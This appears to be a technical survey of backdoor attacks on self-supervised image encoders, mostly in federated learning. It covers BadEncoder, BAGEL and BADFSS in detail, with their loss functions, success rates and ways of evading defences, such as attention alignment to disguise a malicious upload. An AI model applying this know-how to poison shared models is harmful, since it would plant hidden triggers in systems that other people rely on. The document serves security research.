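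$$\max_{X_p}\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,x_r)\in P} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x), f_{\theta^*}(x_r)\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}(X_c \cup X_p;\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is the victim's contrastive loss. To solve this directly, the attacker would have to work out how each poisoned image changes the trained encoder, without knowing the clean images or the loss. The joined pictures avoid the calculation. When the victim minimises the ordinary loss on them, the similarity that the attacker wants goes up as well.

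PoisonedEncoder originally had no trigger. Liu and colleagues wanted particular clean inputs, such as a certain photo of a stop sign, to end up in the wrong class. CorruptEncoder, published in 2024, adds a trigger to the idea. According to Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, it places the trigger and a cut-out object of the target class on a background picture. The attacker chooses the layout to maximise

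$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where $s$ is the crop size, $S$ its maximum, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that one crop contains only the object and the other only the trigger. If both probabilities were 0.3 at every size, $p$ would be 0.09. Most pairs of views would then teach the encoder nothing useful to the attacker.

Noisy Alignment, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced in August 2025, also joins two pictures. One is a reference image of the target class, and the other is an arbitrary picture, say of a panda, with the trigger on it. The reason for including the panda is geometric. Let $u$ be the reference image's embedding, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the embedding of the triggered panda. Then $v$ has a part of length $a = v^{\top}u$ along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it, and

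$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

If $a$ is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Shrinking the remainder to 0.2 with $a$ unchanged raises the similarity to about 0.95. So the encoder has to ignore the panda as well as recognise the trigger. Saha and colleagues' poisoned pictures can't teach it to ignore the panda, because their trigger appears only on the target class.

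On ImageNet-100, with about 650 poisoned images, Noisy Alignment reached an ASR between 64.8% (SimCLR) and 97.1% (SimSiam). Chen and colleagues also tried to stop the attack by limiting random cropping. When every crop had to cover at least 80% of the picture, the ASR dropped from 82.3% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy dropped from 66.1% to 42.9%, because contrastive learning also depends heavily on random cropping. Without any random cropping, accuracy was 36.1%.

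### BadEncoder and control over training

In BadEncoder (2022), the attacker takes a clean pre-trained encoder and fine-tunes it with a loss designed for the attack, using a set of unlabelled images and a reference image of the target class. Anyone who then downloads the altered encoder gets the backdoor. Like model poisoning, this attack requires control over training.

A malicious client in a federation has most of what BadEncoder requires, but its altered encoder must then survive averaging and further training by other clients.

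Chen and colleagues treat attacks of this type as an upper limit on what poisoned images could achieve. In their ImageNet-100 tests, BadEncoder's ASR was between 94.2% and 98.4%. But on CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment beat BadEncoder with three of the four training methods, so the limit isn't strict.

### Results in a federation

In *BADFSS*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues ran four of these attacks in a federation of five clients, one of them malicious. The clients trained a ResNet-18 encoder with MoCo v2 for 100 rounds of five passes each. Poisoned images made up 1% of all the training data, which for CIFAR-10 means 500 of the malicious client's 10,000 images. The table gives the ASR for downstream classifiers trained with 10% of the labels.

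| Dataset | Saha and colleagues | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.51% | 42.37% | 49.23% | 60.35% |
| GTSRB | 35.05% | 38.64% | 50.15% | 67.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.28% | 34.12% | 42.31% | 55.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 31.57% | 37.92% | 41.79% | 61.28% |

These results are far below the 96.05% that Zhang and colleagues' own attack reached on CIFAR-10, but 29% on CIFAR-100 is still a large effect, because the ASR there is around 1% without an attack. On CIFAR-10, all four attacks did somewhat better when the classifier had only 1% of the labels. The PoisonedEncoder figures must describe an adapted version, because the ASR is measured on images with a trigger and the original attack doesn't use one.

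Saha and colleagues' attack alters a few pictures but not the training procedure, and it hardly affected clean accuracy when encoders were trained centrally. In the federation, clean accuracy fell from 81.01% to 75.59% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.03% to 31.62% on CIFAR-100. These drops are puzzling because a client that trains normally on mostly normal pictures shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so the runs may have differed in some other way.

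Qian and colleagues had even less success with poisoned images. In their scenario, an attacker posts triggered images on public websites and clients download them. They put a trigger on all the truck images in CIFAR-10, or all the camel images in CIFAR-100, and trained for 100 rounds. They describe the effect as minimal, and plot the ASR but don't give a figure. If "all" is meant literally, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, ten times the share that Zhang and colleagues used.

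Zhang and colleagues also applied four attacks from supervised learning to the federation. In these attacks the malicious client does control its training, and it trains a backdoored classifier instead of following the contrastive method.

| Supervised attack | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | 56.32% | 71.28% |
| LIRA | 54.79% | 69.63% |
| CS | 59.32% | 29.54% |
| DBA | 61.54% | 43.67% |

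Latent and LIRA had a higher attack success rate than BadEncoder, so training with labels can plant a backdoor here. But clean accuracy was 19 to 26 points below the 81.01% of an encoder without an attack, so anyone who tested the encoder would notice. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to averaging networks that clients have trained for different objectives.

### Cropping, augmentation or averaging?

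Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of poisoned images to random cropping. They say the attacks rely on the trigger appearing in only one of the two views, which cropping can't guarantee. Qian and colleagues name the same requirement. This requirement fits PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, which were built around separate crops, but it conflicts with a control test by Saha and colleagues, in which their attack almost stopped working when only one view contained the trigger.

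There is better evidence that augmentation, the random altering of images during training, weakens these attacks. The corner test shows this for the pasted square, and the blur test shows it for CTRL. Zhang and colleagues did not test CTRL, but it would probably have worked poorly in their experiments because their clients used Gaussian blur. But central training alters images in the same way, so augmentation can't explain any weakness specific to federations.

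The remaining possible explanation is averaging. Qian and colleagues argue that poisoned images create only a weak link between trigger and target, and that the link differs from one local encoder to the next, so averaging removes it. Training on the same poisoned images once centrally and once in a federation would test this directly. Neither paper describes such a test, but other researchers' results from central training on CIFAR-10 allow a rough comparison. The ranges below cover three or four training methods, and a dash means the researchers reported no CIFAR-10 result.

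| Attack | Li and colleagues, central | Chen and colleagues, central | Dai and colleagues, central | Zhang and colleagues, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 33.2–53.1% | 40.1–69.2% | about 13–39% | 31.5% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 10.7–11.1% | – | about 10% | 42.4% |
| CorruptEncoder | – | – | about 10% | 49.2% |
| CTRL | 61.9–85.3% | 11.2–22.0% | about 10–98% | – |
| Noisy Alignment | – | 72.6–85.6% | over 88% | – |
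| BadEncoder | – | 65.1–81.8% | – | 60.4% |

The results from central training disagree too much to reveal a modest effect of averaging, partly because the papers used different amounts of poison. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images, or 500, as did Dai and colleagues. Chen and colleagues give their rate as 0.5% but report about 2,500 poisoned images, which is 5% of CIFAR-10. Even so, Saha and colleagues' attack was already weak in central training, and its federated result lies within the range that Dai and colleagues found there.

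The results for PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder are stranger, since both attacks did much better in the federation than in central training. Dai and colleagues attribute the central failures to their choice of trucks as the target class, because the thousands of clean truck pictures in CIFAR-10 interfered with the link between truck and trigger. But the federation's clients also trained on CIFAR-10, so the same problem should have arisen there. The better results in the federation seem more likely to come from differences in how the researchers implemented the two attacks than from any benefit of averaging.

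Averaging doesn't remove every backdoor. In Qian and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the server averaged the clients' weights as usual, but malicious clients that controlled their own training still reached an ASR above 95% when they made up 20% of the federation. At most, then, averaging removes backdoors that were already weak.

Zhang and colleagues modified these attacks with a step from their own, in which the malicious client adjusts its encoder to resemble the global one before uploading it. CorruptEncoder's ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.23% to 77.15% and PoisonedEncoder's from 42.37% to 60.49%, but that of Saha and colleagues' attack rose only from 31.51% to 37.54%. A mismatch with the global encoder may therefore have weakened the first two attacks considerably during averaging. The added step also preserves the encoder's response to the trigger, however, so the experiment doesn't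 isolate the effect of averaging. The step also requires control over training.

Noisy Alignment would be a better test of whether poisoned images are enough. Chen and colleagues tried it only in central training, and the two federated studies, both from 2024, were done too early to include it. The number of images would not be an obstacle, since the single malicious client in Zhang and colleagues' federation held 10,000. If the attack remained mostly effective after averaging, an attacker could plant a backdoor by getting images into clients' datasets, without taking over any client's software.

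## Steering triggered images towards a target class: BAGEL and Qian et al.

A malicious client that controls its own training can drop the contrastive loss and train the encoder directly to place triggered images where the attacker wants them. Huang and colleagues built BAGEL on this idea in 2023. Qian and colleagues built a similar attack in 2024 and tested their own defence against it. Both groups adapted the loss that Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) designed in *BadEncoder* to alter an already trained encoder.

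### A loss with three terms

The attacker chooses a trigger $e$ and a reference image $x_r$ of the target class. Let $f$ be a clean encoder, $\tilde f$ the copy that the malicious client is training, and $x \oplus e$ the image $x$ with the trigger on it. With one trigger and one reference image, the client minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\lambda_1}{|D_i|}\sum_{x\in D_i} s\big(\tilde f(x\oplus e),\,\tilde f(x_r)\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\, s\big(\tilde f(x_r),\, f(x_r)\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda_3}{|D_i|}\sum_{x\in D_i} s\big(\tilde f(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

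Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $D_i$ is the client's set of images, and the three $\lambda$s are weights, which are 1 by default in both papers. Every term has a minus sign, so lowering the loss means raising the similarities.

The first term moves the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference image. A downstream classifier will then put them in the same class as the reference image. With only this term, the encoder could bring the two together by moving the reference image's embedding instead, so a reference photo of a truck might end up among the ships. The second term prevents this by keeping the reference image's embedding where the clean encoder puts it. The third term does the same for all clean images.

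Suppose triggered images start with an average similarity of 0.3 to the reference image. The client's copy is identical to the clean encoder at first, so the second and third terms are both at their minimum of −1 and the loss is −2.3. The lowest possible loss is −3, and the remaining 0.7 must come from the first term. Since $x$ and $x \oplus e$ differ only in the trigger, the encoder must respond to the trigger to move the embedding of $x \oplus e$ while leaving that of $x$ in place.

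Jia and colleagues tested the terms by removing them one at a time. They altered an encoder trained centrally on CIFAR-10 and built a classifier for STL-10, with trucks as the target class. Before the attack, the classifier's accuracy was 76.14%, and it labelled 10.38% of triggered images as trucks.

| Term removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| first (triggered images match the reference) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
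| second (reference keeps its embedding) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| third (clean images keep their embeddings) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

The third term is meant to protect accuracy, but the attack also fails without it. Jia and colleagues explain that the damaged classifier then no longer recognises the reference image as a truck, so it puts triggered images in the same wrong class. Without the third term, an encoder could also satisfy the first two by giving every image the reference image's embedding, much as a method without negatives can collapse to a constant output.

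The choice of reference image matters for the same reason. With three different truck photos, each used alone, the ASR was 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The last is well below the 10.38% before the attack, so the attack probably moved the triggered images, but into another class. With all three photos together, the ASR was 99.24%, and Jia and colleagues conclude that one correctly classified reference image is enough.

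### Why clean embeddings also provide a disguise

A downstream classifier receives only embeddings, so if the altered encoder gives clean images the same embeddings as before, a classifier trained on them will be just as accurate.

In a federation, the third term also limits how far the malicious client's weights move, because the client starts from the global encoder and any change that disturbs clean embeddings raises the loss. Different networks can compute the same function, so matching outputs don't guarantee matching weights, but brief training from a shared starting point usually leads to a nearby solution. Qian and colleagues report only minimal differences in weights between backdoored and benign encoders, so a server that looks for unusual weights will find little. Benign clients also move away from the global encoder, because each trains on its own mix of classes with randomly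 altered views.

Averaging similar weights should also preserve accuracy. Supervised attacks lowered accuracy in a federation, and Zhang and colleagues attributed this to averaging networks with different objectives. The third term reduces that conflict because it keeps the malicious encoder performing the benign clients' task on clean images.

BAGEL and Qian et al. use different clean encoders for the comparison. In BAGEL, $f$ is the current global encoder, so it changes every round and may already contain part of the backdoor. Qian et al. use the last global encoder from before the attack and keep it fixed.

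### BAGEL: shared and separate targets

Huang and colleagues wanted to plant three backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger and one hand-picked reference image. The target classes were the digit one for an SVHN classifier, trucks for CIFAR-10 and yield signs for GTSRB. The clients trained the encoder on a fourth dataset, STL-10, so every result involves a classifier for images from a dataset the encoder was not trained on.

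They compared two ways of dividing the work among three malicious clients. In the "centralized" attack, every malicious client plants all three backdoors, while in the "decentralized" attack, each plants one. Both attacks take place in an ordinary federation, so "shared targets" and "separate targets" are clearer names.

Benign clients first trained a ResNet-50 encoder for 200 rounds. In each attack round, the server combined updates from the three malicious clients and seven randomly chosen benign ones, so 30% of the participants were always malicious. The malicious clients made ten passes over their data per round, and the benign clients made one. The table gives the ASR of the final encoder, averaged over ten runs.

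| Classifier | Clients' data | No attack | Shared targets | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | IID | 30.87% | 78.49% | 90.44% |
| SVHN | non-IID | 35.57% | 74.82% | 82.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 11.58% | 93.28% | 96.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 11.42% | 88.95% | 91.23% |
| GTSRB | IID | 18.01% | 95.54% | 95.77% |
| GTSRB | non-IID | 19.48% | 95.13% | 95.17% |

Both attacks worked on all three classifiers. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its level without an attack for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but fell by four to five points for SVHN, where it was only 61% to begin with. Huang and colleagues also compared the embeddings of triggered test images with those of the reference images. Most similarities were close to 1, as expected from the first term of the loss.

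Separate targets did better in every row, although the difference on GTSRB is negligible. Both variants put about the same total weight on each backdoor, even though with separate targets only one client works on each backdoor instead of three. This is because BAGEL's loss averages over the targets, so a client with three targets gives each of them a third of the weight, and three such clients add up to about one full client per target. Separate targets may still do better because each client has to fit only one trigger into its encoder instead of three at once.

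Huang and colleagues tried two defences, both from supervised federated learning. FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients that keep sending similar updates, on the assumption that one attacker controls them. "Clip & Noise" shrinks any update above a set size and then adds random noise. FoolsGold kept the ASR of the shared-target attack low throughout. With separate targets, it only delayed the ASR's rise to a high value, because the three clients' updates no longer resembled one another. Clip & Noise stopped neither attack.

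Clip & Noise did work against a one-shot version of the attack, in which the malicious clients attack once every 100 rounds and multiply their updates by 100 to outweigh the benign ones. The scaled updates were large enough for the server to clip. Without a defence, the ASR rose suddenly in each attack round and then declined until the next.

### The effect of the malicious share

Qian and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%, whereas BAGEL's experiments kept it fixed. Their federation had 25 clients, and the server picked 10 at random in each round. The benign clients trained a ResNet-18 encoder with SimCLR. The attack began when the encoder had nearly converged and lasted 30 rounds, during which the malicious clients put the trigger on all their images. The target classes were trucks for CIFAR-10, airplanes for STL-10 and camels for CIFAR-100.

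Here too, the malicious clients either all trained with the same trigger, or each trained with only a piece of it and the attacker used the assembled pattern at test time. Splitting a trigger is an idea from supervised federated learning, where it had made backdoors stronger. The table gives the ASR for both versions.

| Malicious share | CIFAR-10, one trigger | CIFAR-10, split | STL-10, one trigger | STL-10, split | CIFAR-100, one trigger | CIFAR-100, split |
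|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.49% | 16.59% | 54.16% | 25.45% | 15.97% | 2.16% |
| 20% | 96.89% | 95.59% | 99.53% | 95.69% | 75.25% | 67.92% |
| 30% | 99.80% | 96.32% | 99.98% | 99.58% | 96.48% | 83.05% |
| 40% | 99.98% | 99.93% | 100% | 99.95% | 98.70% | 96.22% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed between 69.9% and 71.2%, compared with 70.52% without an attack. On CIFAR-100, it was about one percentage point lower than the original 45.16%, even when four in ten clients were malicious.

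Splitting the trigger never raised the attack success rate (ASR). With 10% of clients malicious, it almost removed the backdoor on CIFAR-10, where the ASR without an attack was 13.03%. On average, only one malicious client then takes part in each round, so the encoder is trained on each piece of the trigger only occasionally. Qian et al. suggest that split triggers might still be harder to detect, because the malicious encoders differ more from one another.

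On CIFAR-100, Qian et al. observed large swings in the ASR from round to round once it had become high, which a table of results does not show. They attribute the swings to the dataset's many similar classes and to malicious clients changing the encoder too strongly.

### Why success jumps between 10% and 20%

Doubling the malicious share from 10% to 20% raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 by 40 points and on CIFAR-100 by 59. Part of the reason is that the server picks clients at random. Ten percent of 25 is two and a half, so there were presumably two or three malicious clients. With two, the chance that the server picks neither of them in a given round is

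$$\frac{15}{25}\cdot\frac{14}{24} = 0.35$$

and with three it is about 0.20. In 30 rounds, there would be 6 to 10 rounds in which benign clients overwrote the backdoor unopposed. With five malicious clients the chance is below 0.06, or fewer than two such rounds.

A second reason is that the ASR doesn't rise in proportion to the change in the embeddings. A downstream classifier assigns a triggered image to its original class until the embedding crosses a boundary, and then assigns it to the target class. Let $b$ be how far the global encoder has moved triggered images towards the reference image, from 0 for no movement to 1 for a complete match. Suppose, as a rough model, that each malicious client restores $b$ to 1 in its own copy, each benign client's training removes a fifth of it, and the server's averaging produces the average of these values. If $m$ is the malicious share in each round,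 then

$$b_{t+1} = m + 0.8\,(1-m)\,b_t, \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad b = \frac{m}{0.2 + 0.8\,m}$$

This gives $b = 0.36$ for a share of 10%, 0.56 for 20% and 0.68 for 30%. If the boundary lies about halfway for most images, their embeddings cross it between 10% and 20%, although $b$ grows by only 0.2. The factor of one fifth is arbitrary and embeddings don't average this neatly, but the jump appears wherever the embeddings cross the boundary, whatever the exact numbers are.

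The attack also had a fixed length. Qian and colleagues found that the ASR rises more slowly when fewer clients are malicious, so some of the difference after 30 rounds may exist because the ASR hadn't levelled off yet.

Supervised federated learning shows a similar pattern. *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021) reports that one malicious client in ten barely planted a backdoor, while two did better. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023), the success rate on CIFAR-10 after ten rounds of attack was 69% with one malicious client among the ten in each round, 82% with two and 86% with four. The largest increase is again from one to two, but it is only 13 points. The number of malicious clients per round was fixed in that experiment, so every round had at least one.

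The 20% figure is not a general threshold. In BAGEL's separate-target attack, only one of the ten clients in each round worked on a given backdoor, yet the ASR on CIFAR-10 was above 90%. The main differences are that this client took part in every attack round and trained for ten passes, while the benign clients trained for one. An operator who assumes a server is safe with fewer than 10% malicious clients is also assuming that those clients train no more and participate no more often than benign ones.

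### Timing, data and choice of network

Earlier research on supervised federated learning advised attackers to wait until the model had nearly converged, since an early attack would harm accuracy. Qian and colleagues compared early and late attacks with 20% malicious clients and one trigger, starting the early attack in round 5 for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and in round 35 for CIFAR-100. The ASR rose in both, but much faster in the late attack. To their surprise, the early attack didn't reduce accuracy. Malicious clients might hold back training, because the third term of the loss ties them to a clean encoder from before the attack, which is still poor after five rounds, but the other 80% of clients presumably improved the encoder enough to make up for it.

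Differences between the clients' data have no consistent effect on the ASR. With 20% malicious clients, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 91.42% when the clients had similar data and 96.89% when each had only two classes. On CIFAR-100, it was higher with similar data, at 83.56% compared with 75.25% when each client had four classes. Huang and colleagues always measured a higher ASR with similar data, but the difference was less than eight points. The weights in the loss matter even less. When Qian and colleagues varied the ratio of the attack terms to the clean-image term from 5:1 to 1:5, the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed between 96.9% and 99.4%.

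The backdoor also carried over to classifiers for other datasets.

| Encoder trained on | Classifier for | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.70% | 99.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 4.79% | 98.12% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8.92% | 96.87% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 6.36% | 81.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 11.72% | 99.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | 5.73% | 99.97% |

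Accuracy on clean images changed by less than two points in all six cases. The CIFAR-100 encoder produced almost perfect backdoors for the other two datasets, so the weaker results for CIFAR-100 classifiers probably have more to do with the difficulty of telling 100 similar classes apart than with any resistance in the encoder.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the HPE attack, used this attack as a baseline with MoCo v2, one malicious client among five and 1% poisoned images. They measured an ASR between 77.9% and 95.8% across eight pairs of training dataset and classifier. But accuracy fell more than in the original study. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, it dropped from 77.23% to 67.36%, which a user could well notice. The third term evidently doesn't preserve accuracy equally well in every setting.

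The choice of network made a larger difference. With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, Qian and colleagues obtained these results:

| Network | Clean accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.35% | 96.89% |
| ResNet-34 | 67.67% | 85.14% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.73% | 88.93% |
| VGG19 | 46.85% | 43.99% |

VGG19 lacks the residual connections that let information skip layers in a ResNet. Qian and colleagues suggest that these connections give the encoder a shortcut from the trigger to the target class. They may be right, but the VGG19 encoder was also much worse at its ordinary task. A classifier that is wrong on more than half of clean images may well misclassify the reference image, and Jia and colleagues showed that this alone can make the attack fail. Testing the attack on a VGG19 encoder with about 70% accuracy would separate the two explanations. Until then, the result is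 a poor reason to choose VGG19 for security.

### What the attacker needs

Both attacks are model poisoning, so they require full control of the malicious clients. This is realistic for an organisation that runs its own training software, but harder for a phone owner who can't easily modify the app. Qian and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the encoder's architecture, which every client must know to train it.

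The attacker also needs an image of the target class, so must guess which classes later classifiers will recognise. A photo of a truck is easy to find, and many classifiers for street scenes will have a truck class. To attack an encoder for endoscopy images, the attacker would need a suitable medical image and some idea of which diagnoses matter.

The malicious clients' images don't have to match those of the benign clients, although it helps. Huang and colleagues gave the benign clients CIFAR-10 and the malicious clients one of three other datasets. The separate-target attack reached an ASR on CIFAR-10 of 63.23% with about 20,000 animal pictures, 67.96% with STL-10, and 95.85% with ImageNet32, a collection of 1.28 million small pictures. The researchers suggest that such a large collection is more likely to contain images like those of the benign clients. But STL-10 shares nine of its ten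 classes with CIFAR-10 and did little better than the animal pictures, so size and variety may matter more than resemblance. For SVHN and GTSRB, the ASR was above 88% with all three datasets.

Finally, the attacker has to keep taking part in training. Huang and colleagues note that the global encoder quickly loses the backdoor unless the server selects malicious clients in many rounds. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the ASR of Qian and colleagues' attack was 95.75% when the malicious clients left, 82.92% after 50 rounds of benign training, and 58.72% after 100. An attack near the end of training avoids most of this decline because few benign rounds remain before the server releases the encoder.

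## BADFSS: one client among five

BADFSS, which Zhang and colleagues presented at IJCAI in August 2024, uses labels that the attacker privately adds to the malicious client's own images. A second stage of training then prepares the malicious encoder for averaging. BAGEL and Qian et al. instead steer triggered images towards a reference image. Zhang and colleagues call BADFSS the first backdoor attack on FSSL, but Huang and colleagues posted BAGEL in November 2023, and Qian and colleagues posted their attack in May 2024.

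### Private labels tie the trigger to a class

Clients in FSSL have no labels, but an attacker can sort some of its own pictures by hand. The labels only record which pictures belong together, so they don't have to match the class names of any later classifier. Suppose the target class is horses. The malicious client pastes the trigger at random positions on horse pictures, mixes them with labelled pictures of other classes, and trains its encoder with

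$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$, is the ordinary contrastive loss over all the client's images, and it preserves the encoder's general ability. The second part is a supervised contrastive loss, which ties the trigger to the target class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|B_p|}\sum_{i\in B_p}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

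Here $z_i$ is the projection head's output for view $i$, $B_p$ is the set of views of labelled images in the batch, $P(i)$ contains all other views with the same label as $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The sum in the denominator covers every other view in the batch. Ordinary contrastive learning gives each view one positive partner, but this loss pairs a view labelled "horse" with every other view that has that label.

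The supervised loss treats other horses as positives, which the ordinary loss treats as negatives. For example, a view of a triggered horse might have a similarity of 0.9 to its own second view, 0.2 to another horse and 0.1 to a ship. At a temperature of 0.5, the ordinary loss is 0.37, and the supervised loss, which averages over the second view and the other horse, is 1.07. If the other horse's similarity rises to 0.9, the supervised loss falls to 0.79, while the ordinary loss rises to 0.79. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

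The malicious client also changes the random alterations so that the trigger appears in only one of a picture's two views. The other view shows an ordinary horse, and the loss pulls the trigger towards clean views of all the labelled horses in the batch. Saha and colleagues' attack almost stopped working when they restricted the trigger to one view, but their loss had no labels to connect one picture with another.

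Zhang and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to 0, which removes the supervised loss. The ASR then reached 40%, similar to attacks that only poison images. Much of BADFSS's success therefore depends on the labels. Increasing $\lambda$ raised the ASR without clearly changing accuracy. They explain that grouping images by class also helps the encoder with its normal task.

### Attention alignment

After the first stage, the malicious encoder responds to the trigger but differs from the encoders of the benign clients. Attention alignment reduces this difference by comparing the encoders' internal activations. In a convolutional network, each layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, whose values show how strongly the layer responds at each position in the image. For layer $l$ with $C$ channels $F^l_1,\dots,F^l_C$, the attention map is the average squared response at each position:

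$$A^l(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big|F^l_c(x)\big|^2$$

To compare two encoders $G_1$ and $G_2$ on the same image, the client scales each map to length 1 and adds up the distances over the layers:

$$D(G_1,G_2;x) = \sum_{l}\left\lVert \frac{A^l_1(x)}{\lVert A^l_1(x)\rVert_2} - \frac{A^l_2(x)}{\lVert A^l_2(x)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

Before alignment begins, the client saves a frozen copy of its backdoored encoder. It then trains the encoder it will upload, $G_{\mathrm{local}}$, to minimise

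$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D\big(G_{\mathrm{global}},G_{\mathrm{local}};x\big) + D\big(G_{\mathrm{frozen}},G_{\mathrm{local}};x\oplus e\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the client's images and $x \oplus e$ is the image with the trigger. The first term matches the global encoder on clean images, which protects accuracy and makes the upload look less unusual. Used alone, it would also weaken the backdoor, so the second term keeps the response to triggered images close to that of the frozen copy.

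The first term here has a similar purpose to the third term of BAGEL's loss, but it compares attention maps, which record only where a layer responds, rather than embeddings. If one encoder has values of 3 and 0 in two channels at some position and another has 0 and 3, both maps show 4.5, although the channels may stand for different features. Alignment is therefore a looser constraint than it might seem, and its effect has to be judged from experiments.

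Zhang and colleagues argue that alignment increases the malicious encoder's weight in the global encoder. This can't be literally true under FedAvg, where a client's weight depends only on how many images it holds. A likelier explanation is that similar networks lose less when the server averages them. Alignment might also raise the client's weight under L-DAWA, which gives more weight to layers that stay close to the previous global encoder.

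### Results with one malicious client in five

The main experiments had one malicious client among five and trained a ResNet-18 encoder with MoCo v2. Zhang and colleagues also tested the poisoned-image attacks in this federation. The malicious client took part in all 100 rounds, and the stated poisoning rate was 1% of the samples. The classifiers used the same dataset as the encoder. The table gives results for classifiers trained with 10% of the labels, with and without the alignment stage.

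| Dataset | ASR, full attack | ASR, without alignment | ACC, full attack | ACC, without alignment | ACC, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.05% | 78.12% | 80.45% | 73.96% | 81.01% |
| GTSRB | 90.35% | 81.77% | 88.92% | 74.01% | 90.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.91% | 85.14% | 46.91% | 38.56% | 47.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.13% | 59.95% | 23.13% | 22.96% | 24.14% |

Alignment mattered most for concealing the attack. Without it, accuracy fell by 7 to 17 points on three of the four datasets, enough to make a user suspicious, while the full attack lowered accuracy by less than two points on every dataset. Alignment also raised ASR, but the gain varied more, from about 6 points on CIFAR-100 to 25 on Tiny ImageNet.

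Alignment also raised BadEncoder's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 60.35% to 78.91% and its accuracy from 70.52% to 78.54%. BADFSS without alignment had almost the same ASR as BadEncoder with alignment, so neither the labels nor alignment alone explains the 96%.

The attack depended little on how the benign clients trained. Across six self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, the ASR ranged from 90.50% with BYOL to 97.98% with SwAV, which compares how two views fall into clusters. Zhang and colleagues had considered that supervised contrastive training might clash with BYOL and SimSiam, which use no negatives, but SimSiam's ASR was 92.74%. The ASR was above 96% with ResNet-50 and a wider variant of it. Two tools for reconstructing triggers, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, had little effect.

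Some of the published numbers call for caution, however. In six of the eight rows of the main comparison, including all four for classifiers trained with 1% of the labels, BADFSS's ACC and ASR have the same two digits after the decimal point, as in 46.91% and 90.91% for CIFAR-100. Any one row would match by chance about one time in a hundred.

The table for uneven data has a similar pattern. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, all six CIFAR-100 figures have the same digits after the decimal point as the corresponding CIFAR-10 figures, and all six Tiny ImageNet figures match those for GTSRB in the same way. For example, accuracy under attack at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 73.04% on CIFAR-10 and 46.04% on CIFAR-100.

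Chance can't explain so many matches, so these tables probably don't consist entirely of independent measurements, perhaps because of copying errors. In the main comparison, the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results with 10% of the labels don't have matching decimals, so they are safer to rely on. The reported ASR on CIFAR-10 fell only from 96.05% at $\alpha = 10$ to 90.12% at $\alpha = 0.05$ as the data became more uneven, but these figures come from the table with the repeated decimals.

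### Whether one client can poison 1% of the data

BADFSS puts the trigger only on images of the target class, which limits how many images one client can poison. Zhang and colleagues give the maximum as 2% of the dataset. This is correct for CIFAR-10, where each of five equal clients holds 10,000 images and a tenth of them belong to the target class. The maximum is much lower for datasets with more classes. The following figures assume that clients have equal mixtures of classes.

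| Dataset | Images per client | Target-class images per client | Images needed for 1% | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2% |
| GTSRB | 7,840 | about 182 | 392 | about 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The GTSRB row is an average because some traffic signs have more pictures than others. On CIFAR-100, a 1% rate would require all 500 training images of the target class, but the malicious client holds only 100 of them.

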